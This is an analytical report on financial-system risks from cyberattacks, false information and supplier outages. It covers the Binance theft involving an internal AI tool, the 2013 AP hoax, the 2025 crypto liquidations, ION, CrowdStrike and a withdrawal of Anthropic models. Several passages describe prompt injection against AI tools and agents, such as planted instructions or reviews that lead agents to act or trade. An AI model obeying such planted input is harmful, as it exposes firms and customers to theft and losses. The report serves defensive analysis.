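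On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used the second developer's computer, with credentials from the first, to run a malicious script. The first transfers, almost $400 million in total, went through Binance's signing service, which approves payments out of its wallets. In one four-minute burst, 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left five wallets. An internal alert prompted an investigation, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin still left the exchange.

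Binance suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued because the attackers had other ways to authorise transfers. Binance had no procedure for revoking those authorisations and had to devise one during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, and the thieves took an average of about $27 million a minute. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

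Much of this account comes from Binance alone, but the size of the theft can be checked independently because transfers on most blockchains are public. The tracing company TRM Labs followed $6.36 billion across 10 blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a group that works for the North Korean state, and North Korea denies it. Fake job interviews also fit a pattern that security researchers have documented for years.

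So far, only Binance has described what happened inside the company, including the role of the AI tool. A company that has just lost $6.3 billion has an obvious reason to describe the attack as sophisticated. Its account has also changed. *Security Incident Update*, which Binance posted within hours of the theft, mentioned one engineer's laptop, while its account four days later described several computers and the AI tool. Early findings often change for innocent reasons, but the current ones may change too. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt its systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that it has also hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security.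 Their reviews may show how much the AI tool mattered.

### Was the AI tool the only new thing?

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI was the new element, since the attackers needed none of their own. He lists the other parts of the attack as a poisoned package manager (a program that installs other programs), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in how people understand the attack, though this argument doesn't obviously help him sell the system.

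His list matches the published account well. What the AI tool did is unclear from the public accounts, so we can't tell whether the remaining step was new. The attackers may have given the tool instructions in plain language, which it carried out with permissions that the engineer lacked. That would be a new kind of attack, similar to the prompt injection in the laboratory experiments. Or they may have stolen the tool's credentials or replaced the tool with a malicious copy, since they were able to swap legitimate programs for their own. Either of those attacks would have worked with any internal program that had the same access.

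The attackers might have found another way in without the tool, though perhaps more slowly. They already controlled one engineer's computer, knew who worked on the wallet team and had spent months working on the theft.

Segal also calls this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Drift raised much the same question 14 months earlier, although the attackers there used the tool's tokens, not the model itself. Segal advises engineers never to run unvetted code directly on a work computer and to run it instead in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. That would have blocked the September step. He also wants employers to promise in advance not to punish job hunters who report such a mistake, because otherwise job hunters have a personal reason to keep quiet.

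### Between companies and inside one

The Drift theft spread from a supplier to its customers without a separate attack on each customer, which is evidence that delegated access can let an attack spread from one company to another. At Binance, the AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others in the same company. This is evidence that an AI tool can be one step towards a very large theft. Neither theft involved one firm's agent misleading another's.

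The Drift thieves had at least ten days to take data before anyone cut them off, while the Binance thieves had less than four hours to take money. The loss at Binance did not become a general financial crisis. Binance said it would cover the losses from its emergency fund and its own money. An exchange with smaller reserves might have passed them on to its customers, who might have owed money elsewhere. The losses would then have spread through ordinary debts and deposits, with no further role for AI.

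A smaller incident a week later gives some idea of how a theft like Drift's could reach trading. Binance and another exchange, Deribit, removed the keys that linked customers' accounts to SignalPlus, a supplier of trading software, after Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned of a possible security problem (Smith, 2026, *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning*). The cause, scope and impact were still unconfirmed on 5 November, so this shouldn't be counted as a successful attack.

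Keys of this kind can allow software to place orders from a customer's account. A thief who took thousands of them from one supplier could trade from all those accounts at once and move prices against people who had never used the supplier. Revoking the keys stops the thief, but it also stops the software for customers, including any who rely on it to limit their losses. A trader with large borrowed positions may not manage an afternoon without that software, whereas a marketing team can manage without a chat agent for a few weeks.

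### Would better tokens and identities have helped?

The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), which brings together large banks and insurers, proposed controls for AI agents in June 2026. Its paper *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by security specialists from its members, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. It also recommends fixed rules that check an action before it goes through, so that a bank does not depend on a language model's judgement alone. The paper reports no tests of these controls. The two thefts allow a rough test, though the Binance column relies on the company's own account.

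| Remedy | Drift | Binance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Would probably have prevented most of the data theft | Might have stopped the takeover of the developers' computers, or the script |
| Short-lived tokens | Depends on when the thieves copied them | Little effect |
| Verified agent identity | Would probably have blocked copied tokens | Little effect |
| Fixed rules before each action | Would have slowed the exports | Could have prevented most of the loss |

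Narrow permissions work well in both cases. A chat agent that needs to recognise a returning visitor could have a token that looks up one contact at a time and never opens support cases. Permissions are harder to narrow when a firm wants its agent to do more. An agent that drafts replies to support requests, for instance, has to read them. Capping the number of records an agent can read per hour slows a theft, but that helps only if somebody is watching. One of the queries that Larsen and colleagues published was for up to 10,000 support cases. At 100 records an hour, retrieving 10,000 would have taken 100 hours, and the thieves had more than twice that long.

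At Binance, the important permissions were the AI tool's access and the right to deploy new software to the wallet system. If every deployment had required a colleague's approval, the attackers would have needed that colleague too. But they already controlled two developers' computers, so the requirement could have stopped them only if the approver was outside the team.

An access token that expires after an hour does not stop a thief who can exchange a refresh token for a new access token. If Drift's refresh tokens had expired after 30 days unless the customer approved the connection again, any that the thieves copied by the end of June would have stopped working before 8 August. The limit would have made no difference if the thieves copied them in early August. At Binance, the attackers had access to the developers' own computers, so they could have taken new credentials even if these were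 replaced every day.

Identity checks would also have worked better against the Drift attack than against the Binance one. A service can tie a token to a secret key kept on the supplier's own machines, so that a copied token fails elsewhere. The addresses that Larsen and colleagues listed as signs of the Drift attack included many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Salesforce databases that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own machines would have refused those requests, unless the intruders could also have sent them through Salesloft's systems. The Binance attackers used real computers and real credentials, so an identity check would have approved them.

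The fixed rules are the most promising remedy for a theft of money. EFR gives the example of a customer-service agent that an attacker manipulates into sending a large "refund" to an outside account. A rule blocks any refund that exceeds a set amount or changes the recipient's account number, however persuasive the reason. A similar rule at Binance might have held back $1.4 billion in bitcoin being sent to an unfamiliar address. That rule would have had to run where the wallet developers could not change it, or the malicious script could have switched it off. EFR likewise says that agents should not be able to modify policies, logs or their own access rights.

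### What a signed mandate proves

Payments by consumers' agents need further safeguards because the customer may not be watching when the agent pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates, which are records of what the customer has allowed. A mandate's digital signature stops matching if anyone alters the text. An intent mandate sets out in advance what the agent may buy, such as a washing machine for up to £600 by Friday. A cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part.

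Such mandates would not have protected Drift's customers, because the thieves made no payments. At Binance, the outcome would have depended on who held the signing keys. The blockchains accepted the thieves' transfers because they carried valid authorisation, and Binance had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The thieves got Binance's systems to sign for them, and mandates signed by the same systems would have been just as valid. Mandates that customers signed on their own phones would have been harder to fake, but they would have helped only if the wallets refused any withdrawal without one.

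Mandates help against an agent that exceeds its instructions, or a thief who changes the amount or the goods after the customer has signed. They also leave evidence for a dispute over who should pay. They can't show that the agent chose well. Suppose the agent looking for a washing machine reads a planted review and picks a shop that doesn't exist. The price is £580, the goods match the description and it is only Wednesday. Every signature is valid, but the customer never gets a washing machine.

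The spending limit keeps that loss small for each customer, but it doesn't limit the total. If an attacker misled an agent used by a million people into making one bad £40 purchase for each of them, the losses would come to £40 million, even though every payment could be within its mandate. A bank that checked only the signatures would find nothing wrong. It would be more likely to catch the fraud if it also checked how old the shop was and how many of the bank's customers had agents that first used it that morning.

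## False inputs read by many machines: the AP message of 2013 and the crypto liquidations of 2025

An attacker who falsifies a news report or a price needs access only to its source, whereas the thieves in the Drift and Binance cases had to get inside the systems they stole from. A search of the programs that act on the false information would find no intruder. In 2013, a hijacked news account moved the American stock market this way. The crypto liquidations of October 2025 show the damage a wrong price can do when loans depend on it, though nobody has established that an attacker caused them.

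### Six minutes on 23 April 2013

At 1:07 pm in New York, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, falsely reported two explosions at the White House and said that President Obama was injured. Hackers who called themselves the Syrian Electronic Army had taken over the account (Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026), which had nearly two million followers.

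The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, stood at about 1,578 when the message appeared, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). By 1:10 it had fallen just under 1%, to 1,563.03. It recovered within another three minutes and ended the day at 1,578.78. Wang, Kisling and Lam put the temporary loss at $136 billion in about two minutes. *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, in Business Insurance, cites Reuters data showing a loss of $136.5 billion in three minutes. Both figures measure the fall in the total market value of the companies in the index, although most of their shares were not sold.

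Most of the corrections came too late to prevent the fall. Dataminr, which scans Twitter for investors, warned its clients at 1:11 that the account had probably been hacked, citing a reporter in the White House basement. Vlastelica (2013), in *Hoax tweet tests firms that filter social media for Wall Street*, notes that prices were already recovering by then. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). One trader at the New York Stock Exchange phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House and who was looking at the building and could see nothing unusual.

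### Did machines or people sell first?

Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, states as fact that a program started the selling after it found words such as "explosion" and "White House" in a trusted news source. But Rogow offers no trading records, and regulators had not identified the firm that ran the program.

The best evidence against this account is the 15-second delay between the message and the first reaction by high-frequency traders. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found the delay, according to Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013). Programs that trade on news usually respond within thousandths of a second, so Hunsader concluded that people had probably sold first and machines had followed. The head of Thomson Reuters' automated news business also blamed people, according to The TRADE, but he sold news feeds for the trading programs under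 suspicion. Fifteen seconds is long enough for a person to read a short message and sell, but a program could also have taken that long if it received tweets through a slow service or waited for other accounts to repeat the story.

The evidence that machines made the fall worse is stronger. Traders told Vlastelica and Bloomberg's reporters that falling prices had set off stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops to a chosen level. Firms that normally stand ready to buy also withdrew their offers, so each sale moved the price further. These programs were responding to the market, so none of them had to read the AP's message. A false report may therefore set off many other sellers even if only a few readers, human or automated, act on it.

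### The liquidations of October 2025

Crypto traders often use perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no end date. They put up collateral worth a fraction of the bet. If the collateral no longer covers the likely losses, the exchange's software automatically closes the bet, which is called a liquidation.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump said he would impose an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. American shares lost about $1.5 trillion that day, according to MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026), a summary of Binance's own review. Crypto prices fell sharply for about half an hour and then partly recovered. Over two days, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, including $3.21 billion in one minute, at 21:15 UTC, according to CoinGecko. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo,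 Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) calls $19 billion a lower bound, because many exchanges report only one or two liquidations per second.

Traders with winning bets suffered too. If an exchange cannot close losing positions fast enough and its insurance fund runs out, it closes profitable positions on the other side to balance its books. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes the closures on 10 and 11 October as the largest use of this rule so far. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions under the rule, concentrated in five minutes. A trader who owned bitcoin and had bet against it on Hyperliquid as protection could lose that protection during the crash.

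A little later, Binance used a wrong price for USDe, a stablecoin, which is a token designed to trade at about $1. Its issuer, Ethena, backs it largely with crypto and offsetting bets on futures, whereas the biggest stablecoins rely on dollars and government debt. Binance accepted USDe as collateral and valued it mainly by trades on its own exchange. After 21:36 UTC, USDe fell as low as $0.65 there but stayed close to $1 on the other main markets.

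Normally, traders would have bought USDe on Binance and sold it elsewhere until the prices matched. But Binance's system for moving assets between customers' accounts had been faltering since 21:18, and the Ethereum network, which carries many transfers between exchanges, was congested. Two other tokens that customers used as collateral also fell below their usual value on Binance. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues cite reports that liquidations tied to the three tokens cost customers $600 million.

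### How a wrong price forces a sale

Suppose a trader deposits 100,000 USDe and borrows $75,000 against it. When USDe trades at $1, the loan is 75% of the collateral's value. The exchange sells the collateral if that share exceeds 90%, which happens when USDe drops below about $0.83.

The exchange's price feed now shows $0.65. The collateral appears to be worth $65,000, so the exchange sells all of it at that price. The trader loses the $25,000 stake and still owes $10,000. The buyer pays $65,000 for tokens worth $100,000 on other exchanges. The buyer's $35,000 gain equals the trader's stake plus the remaining debt.

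That gain gives an attacker a reason to push the price down. The attacker could do this by selling enough USDe where few people were buying, without breaking into the exchange or the trader's account. The forced sale then lowers the value of the next borrower's collateral. If the collateral backs a bet that ether will rise, closing the bet means selling ether futures, so a wrong price for USDe can also hurt people who have never owned USDe.

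### What remains in dispute

Binance denies that the fall in USDe caused the crash. Its records show that the market hit its low at 21:20–21:21, about 15 minutes before the severe fall in USDe, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). According to Binance's later review, about 75% of the day's liquidations happened before that fall. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the crash to 20:50 and attributes it to an outside shock. If these times are right, USDe's price on Binance did not start the crash, but it could have caused some of the later liquidations.

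USDe may also have worsened the crash through redemptions. *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (Pablo Azar and Jeff Garofano, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) argues that holders rushed to redeem the token, which forced Ethena to sell ether and lowered ether's price further. The total value of USDe in circulation fell by more than 13%. A reader commenting below the article objects that Ethena had over $9 billion in other stablecoins to pay holders with, and so did not need to sell ether. The article gives no figure for Ethena's ether sales that evening, so the objection is hard to dismiss.

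Two men with an obvious interest in the answer disagree about whether Binance was at fault. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blames Binance for promoting USDe with a 12% yield, which he says encouraged customers to build up debt. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's former chief executive, called the accusations against the exchange "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

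It is even less clear whether anyone planned it. Forgiven, in *Is this crash an attack on Binance and a certain market maker?*, speculates that attackers deliberately exploited the way Binance priced collateral. The timing makes a plot that began with USDe less likely, but someone could still have exploited the pricing rule once the panic had started. Outsiders can't easily check, because *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes detailed intraday liquidation records. No public evidence identifies an attacker, so the episode is evidence about integrity attacks only by analogy.

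### Why share prices recovered and the liquidated positions did not

Once traders knew the AP's report was false, they had no reason to accept a lower price. Crypto prices recovered only in part because the tariff threat was real. USDe itself soon returned to about $1, but this did not help traders whose collateral Binance had already sold, since correcting a price does not undo a liquidation.

The AP hoax also left some people with lasting losses. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at an index level of 1,565, and who bought back at 1,578, lost about 0.8%. In *Meltdown Moments* (2013), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the American derivatives regulator, said that high-frequency traders had probably made money in both directions while others lost money and could not get back in. But a fall of 1% pushes few borrowers past their limits, whereas under the 90% rule in the example, a fall to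 $0.65 does so to everyone who borrowed more than 58.5 cents per token.

Binance paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because of the three tokens. It paid the difference between each token's price at midnight and its price at liquidation, according to Brave New Coin's *USDe Depeg on Binance* (2025). The trader in the example would have received about $35,000 if USDe had returned to $1 by midnight. Such a payment replaces the lost money but does not reopen a bet on bitcoin that the exchange has closed. It also depends on the exchange being able and willing to pay.

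### Defences and their costs

A program can check a report against several sources before it trades. Rogow found that some systems stayed out of the 2013 crash because they checked the AP's message against other news outlets, the location of tweets and wider market movements, and stopped trading when none of these supported it. But checking takes time, and if the report had been true, firms that waited would have sold after everyone else, at lower prices. Competition therefore pushes firms to check less.

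The sources used to confirm a story must also be independent of each other. In April 2025, a false headline about a pause in American tariffs spread from accounts on X to the broadcaster CNBC and then to Reuters, according to the newsletter Signpost. A program that waited for Reuters to confirm the story would have treated it as confirmed. The same problem now affects language-model agents. Wang and Saxena found that a single invented post could lead them to trade.

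An exchange can use the median, or middle value, of the prices on several markets. If three exchanges show USDe at $0.65, $0.99 and $1, the median is $0.99 and the trader in the example keeps the collateral. The average would be $0.88, which is still safe, but it would fall below the limit if the wrong price were $0.10 instead of $0.65. The median fails if two of the three markets are wrong, or if two copy the same feed.

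Delays average a price over time, and fixed prices ignore the market. The table applies each rule to the same $75,000 loan in two cases. In the first, one exchange shows $0.65 for 39 minutes, about as long as Binance's price was wrong, while USDe is worth $1 elsewhere. In the second, USDe falls steadily from $1 to $0.50 on every market over two hours. The figures assume that the exchange can sell at the current price and that the borrower does not repay any shortfall.

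| Price the exchange uses | Wrong price on one exchange | Real collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest price on that exchange | Sells at once | Sells after 40 minutes and recovers the whole loan |
| Median of three exchanges | No sale | Sells after 40 minutes and recovers the whole loan |
| One-hour average on that exchange | Sells after 29 minutes | Sells after 70 minutes and loses about $4,200 |
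| Four-hour average on that exchange | No sale | Sells after 2 hours 20 minutes and loses $25,000 |
| Fixed at $1 | No sale | Never sells and is left $25,000 short |

A delay protects borrowers only if it is long compared with the duration of the error, and a delay that long can be expensive for the lender. The median does best here because only one of the three markets shows the wrong price. It would offer no protection if an attacker or a panic moved prices in all three.

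Limits on price moves can miss small falls like those the AP hoax caused. In 2013, American exchanges paused trading in most shares that fell 10% within five minutes. Apple, Exxon Mobil and other large companies lost only about 1% after the hoax, so trading in them continued. A limit tight enough to pause it would also have interrupted trading on many ordinary days. Pauses can also trap borrowers in their positions, as Binance's outage did to some customers in October 2025, so an exchange that pauses trading needs to pause liquidations as well.

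After the crash, Binance added redemption prices, which reflect what holders can get by returning a token to its issuer, to its valuation of the three tokens, and set a soft minimum price for USDe. The lending service Aave was already treating USDe as equal to USDT, the largest stablecoin, which spared its borrowers from the false price. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* warns that such a rule can also hide a real loss. A month later, other stablecoins that lending markets had accepted as collateral did fail. An earlier study had found negligible public lending exposure to them, but *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) searched more widely and found far more.

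## One supplier, many firms: ION, CrowdStrike and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A bank that rents software often has no backup running that could take over if the supplier's service stops. Hackers caused such an interruption at ION in 2023, as did a faulty update at CrowdStrike in 2024 and a government order at Anthropic in 2026. The ION and CrowdStrike interruptions did not involve AI models, so they are evidence about AI suppliers only by analogy.

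### The attack on ION's derivatives software

When two traders agree a futures contract, their brokers match their records of it and send the deal to a clearing house, which guarantees payment. The brokers and the clearing house require margin, a deposit against likely losses that they recalculate as prices move. ION, a Dublin company, sells software that does much of this work.

On 31 January 2023, the Russian gang LockBit disabled ION's derivatives software with ransomware, which blocks a victim's systems until the victim pays. ION noticed a problem at 2:30 am in London and took more than five hours to confirm an attack, according to Daily Maverick's *Cyberattack sends derivatives trading back to the 1980s*. The attack hit 42 clients, including the brokers StoneX and Marex and the American clearing arm of the Dutch bank ABN Amro. Macquarie and RBC were also among them, according to *Ion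 cyber outage continues as banks rely on workarounds*.

Staff went back to processing trades by hand, recording deals in spreadsheets and typing them one at a time into the exchanges' websites, sometimes through the night. Their firms no longer had the large back offices that once did this, and many employees were too young to know how. At one London brokerage, programmers built their own trade-matching system within hours.

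The disruption also affected firms that did not use the software, because they could not match their trades with ION's clients. Many clients could not tell whether they were making or losing money, and the missing margin calculations prompted calls for more collateral.

The attack also made banks wary of ION's other products. Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley carefully reviewed trades sent through Fidessa, an ION share-trading platform that the attack had not affected, according to Bloomberg's *Hack of ION Derivatives System Prompts Caution in Other Markets*. Nearly every major bank used Fidessa, so if they had all disconnected from it as a precaution, they could have disrupted share trading without any further attack.

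Regulators lost information too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, told firms to file their best estimates of large traders' positions and correct them later, according to its statement of 2 February (CFTC (2023)). Its weekly report on those positions, due on 3 February, came out on 24 February. The CFTC's *Historical Special Announcements* show that it did not clear the backlog until 21 March, seven weeks after the attack. For a few contracts, including some interest-rate futures, it had to publish estimates of the total positions outstanding.

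The software came back sooner. By 5 February, ION had restored 80–90% of the servers and data for its futures trading service and reconnected two clients, according to *Ion*, a report by Risk.net. American Banker's *Ransomware attack on ION Trading shows markets' vulnerability to hackers* notes that ION's systems returned only after LockBit said the company had paid.

A US Treasury official said that the attack posed no systemic risk, because it affected only a few smaller and mid-sized firms. The directly affected brokers held less than 10% of customers' funds in the American cleared derivatives market, according to *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture*. Many of the biggest American banks happened not to use ION for clearing. The CFTC could not supervise ION directly, a gap that newer laws on critical suppliers try to close in other jurisdictions.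 *Ion wasn't deemed a 'critical' vendor by most clients* reported that many of ION's clients had not classed it as a critical supplier.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, it released an update meant to help Falcon recognise new attack techniques. The update made Falcon read memory outside its permitted area, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

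An attacker who spreads from one computer to another has to get past new defences each time. Even if each compromised machine compromised two more, it would take 23 rounds to reach 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's update reached that many in one round, because every machine already accepted updates directly from the company. Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon software, but *CrowdStrike failure* explains that updates of this kind went to compatible versions automatically. An attacker who took over the update channel would have the same reach, but would first have to break into CrowdStrike.

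Automatic updates protect firms quickly when a new attack technique is already in use. A bank that waits a week for the update is exposed for that week. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* suggests that firms consider releasing updates to one group of users at a time. If the faulty update had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone stopped it. The other 99% would have waited a little longer for protection against the new technique.

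Repairs took much longer than the update took to spread. A computer that crashes every time it starts often cannot download a correction, so staff had to fix many machines by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with CrowdStrike, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The update did not crash machines running Linux or macOS, so a firm that used either alongside Windows could keep part of its systems working.

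The effect on British financial firms varied, but no part of the industry suffered more than the others, and the FCA found minimal harm to consumers. Some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which made the disruption worse. The simultaneous crashes were a correlated response to one fault, while the failures that followed at the firms they served were contagion.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

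On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because restricting access by nationality was difficult, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The two disabled models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

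There seems to be no public report of disruption at a bank, insurer or investment firm, or of how any of them switched to another model. This isn't very surprising, because Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier. Few firms could have built anything important on them, and those that had started testing could go back to an older Claude model.

In *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* (Patience, 2026), an analyst calls the withdrawal the first time a government had used a national-security action to switch off a commercial frontier model already in use. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) describes possible regulation as another reason for companies to use more than one AI supplier. Using two American suppliers would protect a firm less against an order from Washington than against a technical failure, because one order could cover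 both.

Switching models suddenly also carries risks. A bank's agent may behave differently on a new model, and a planted instruction that failed on the old model may work on the new one. If hundreds of firms moved to the same fallback model on the same day, their agents would also become more alike before anyone had had time to test that model.

### Criticality, concentration and substitutability

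The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a case study of the supply chain for generative AI. It sets out how authorities can judge whether dependence on a supplier threatens the wider financial system. A service is critical to a firm if its failure could significantly impair the firm's survival, its essential operations or its ability to meet legal obligations. Concentration is how much firms rely on one or a few suppliers. Substitutability is how easily firms can replace the service, which depends on the cost and time of switching and the number of competing suppliers.

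A supplier's failure is dangerous when its service is critical, many firms share it, and they have no alternative. Any one of these conditions alone is not necessarily dangerous. A service that every bank uses poses little threat if they can replace it in an hour, and so does an irreplaceable service that only one small broker uses.

| Service | Criticality | Concentration | Substitutability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
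| ION's clearing software | High for its clients | Modest across the American market | Low, since manual work was slow and incomplete |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | High on machines that ran essential services | Wide enough to hit many industries at once | Low after a crash, except where firms had other machines |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably low, because they were so new | Total, because only Anthropic offered them | Probably high, because older models still worked |

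A bank's AI supplier may depend on other companies. The Financial Stability Board describes five layers in the AI supply chain: computer chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. A bank that keeps a second company's chatbot as a backup will lose both chatbots if they run on the same cloud service and that service fails. Large technology companies increasingly operate in several layers, which can make switching more expensive. Open-weight models, which a firm can download and run on its own machines, reduce this dependence, but the firm then has to maintain them itself.

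The Board found that financial authorities had made more progress in tracking dependence on suppliers than in tracking other AI risks, but it saw little evidence that they had examined in depth how easily firms could replace a supplier. In the British regulators' surveys, the top three suppliers of AI models made up 44% of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. These figures don't measure how long firms could manage without a supplier.

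Markets may already respond when an AI service stops. The Board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This evidence about AI is more direct than the evidence from ION or CrowdStrike, but it concerns ordinary outages and small changes in trading, not a crisis.

### Would firms be safer without large suppliers?

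Relying on a large supplier can make a firm safer. The Financial Stability Board notes that well-resourced suppliers can help their customers defend against cyberattacks and keep operating. A small insurer can't hire the kind of security team a global cloud company has, and would probably suffer more breaches if it ran everything itself.

Suppose 100 firms run their own systems, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, five firms fail each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is about one in ten million. Suppose all 100 then move to the same supplier, which has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. The average falls to one firm a year, so each firm is right to move. But there is now a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail on the same day.

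Whether the move is good for the system depends on how much worse 100 simultaneous failures are than 100 separate ones. Simultaneous failures could be far worse for payments, because customers would have no working bank to turn to. But the example overstates how independent the firms' failures would be if they kept their own systems, because those systems would often use the same operating systems and open-source software. It also rests on the assumption that the supplier is well defended, which ION's clients had often not checked as closely as they would have for a supplier they considered critical.

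### From a cyber loss to a funding problem

In May 2026, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents could strain banks' funding, leaving them short of cash, and raise doubts about their solvency, meaning whether they own enough to cover what they owe.

A hypothetical bank has £1 billion in cash and £9 billion in loans, and owes £9.6 billion to depositors and others, which leaves £400 million in capital. An attack costs it £300 million in stolen money, repairs and compensation. The bank is still solvent, with £700 million in cash and £100 million in capital. But customers are nervous after three days without access to their accounts, and they withdraw £1.5 billion when service returns.

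The bank is now £800 million short of cash. To raise the money quickly, it sells loans worth £1 billion at a 20% discount. The £200 million loss is twice its remaining capital, so the bank is insolvent. Without the attack, it could have survived the same withdrawals at the same discount with £275 million of capital left. If a central bank had lent it the £800 million instead, it would have avoided the sale and kept its £100 million of capital.

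When one supplier's failure hits many banks, several may need to sell assets at the same time. The IMF therefore lists fire sales and strains on cash among the likely results of an incident that affects many institutions. ION's clients reached an early stage of this process, when the outage prompted demands for collateral before anyone knew who had lost money, but they did not get much further. In 2024, a year after the ION attack, the IMF wrote that no cyber incident had yet been systemic, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024).

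The IMF expects AI to make simultaneous attacks more likely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and many banks run the same ones. An attacker with such a model might reach all of these banks through a shared weakness without breaking into any supplier. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the increase in the speed and scale of attacks as more worrying than any new type of attack. It recommends dividing networks into separate parts, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest.

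### When nothing stops working

The interruptions at ION, CrowdStrike and Anthropic were easy to notice because screens went blank or a service stopped responding, and customers started looking for alternatives within hours or days. An integrity attack, which corrupts a system's data or output while the system keeps running, doesn't give customers that warning.

Suppose 50 lenders use the same credit model, and an attacker changes it so that it predicts defaults on 3% of a certain kind of loan when the true figure is 6%. Each lender makes £40 million of these loans a week, so together they lend £16 billion in eight weeks. If they recover nothing from defaulted loans, their losses will be £480 million higher than the model predicted. The defaults may take months to appear, and the model stays available throughout.

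A lender that compared its scores with a competitor's would find that they agreed, because both came from the same model. Researchers have simulated a compromised AI supplier to 220 banks, but the outages at ION and CrowdStrike are a poor guide to how long such an attack would go unnoticed. Releasing an update in stages would do little to expose it, because a test group of 1% would show no crashes.

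Recovery would also be harder. ION's clients knew when their records had stopped being reliable, and the CFTC still took seven weeks to catch up. After an integrity attack, a lender would first have to work out when the model changed, then review every loan it had approved since. It couldn't safely restore last week's copy of the model, because that copy might have been altered too.

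## Insurance: the Change Healthcare attack and claims that arrive together

Insurers, like banks, rent software, so a supplier's failure can stop them from paying claims. They also cover losses at other companies, so they can lose money when a policyholder's supplier fails, even if they have never used that supplier themselves. In 2024, an attack on one supplier, Change Healthcare, disrupted American health insurance for months. No AI failure has yet caused a wave of claims on that scale, but insurers have begun rewriting their policies in case one does.

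### The attack on Change Healthcare

When an American doctor treats an insured patient, the practice usually sends the insurer a claim and waits for payment. Change Healthcare carries claims, payments and other information between doctors, pharmacists, health insurers and governments. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns a large health insurer, bought Change in late 2022 after the Department of Justice failed to block the deal in court, according to Fierce Healthcare.

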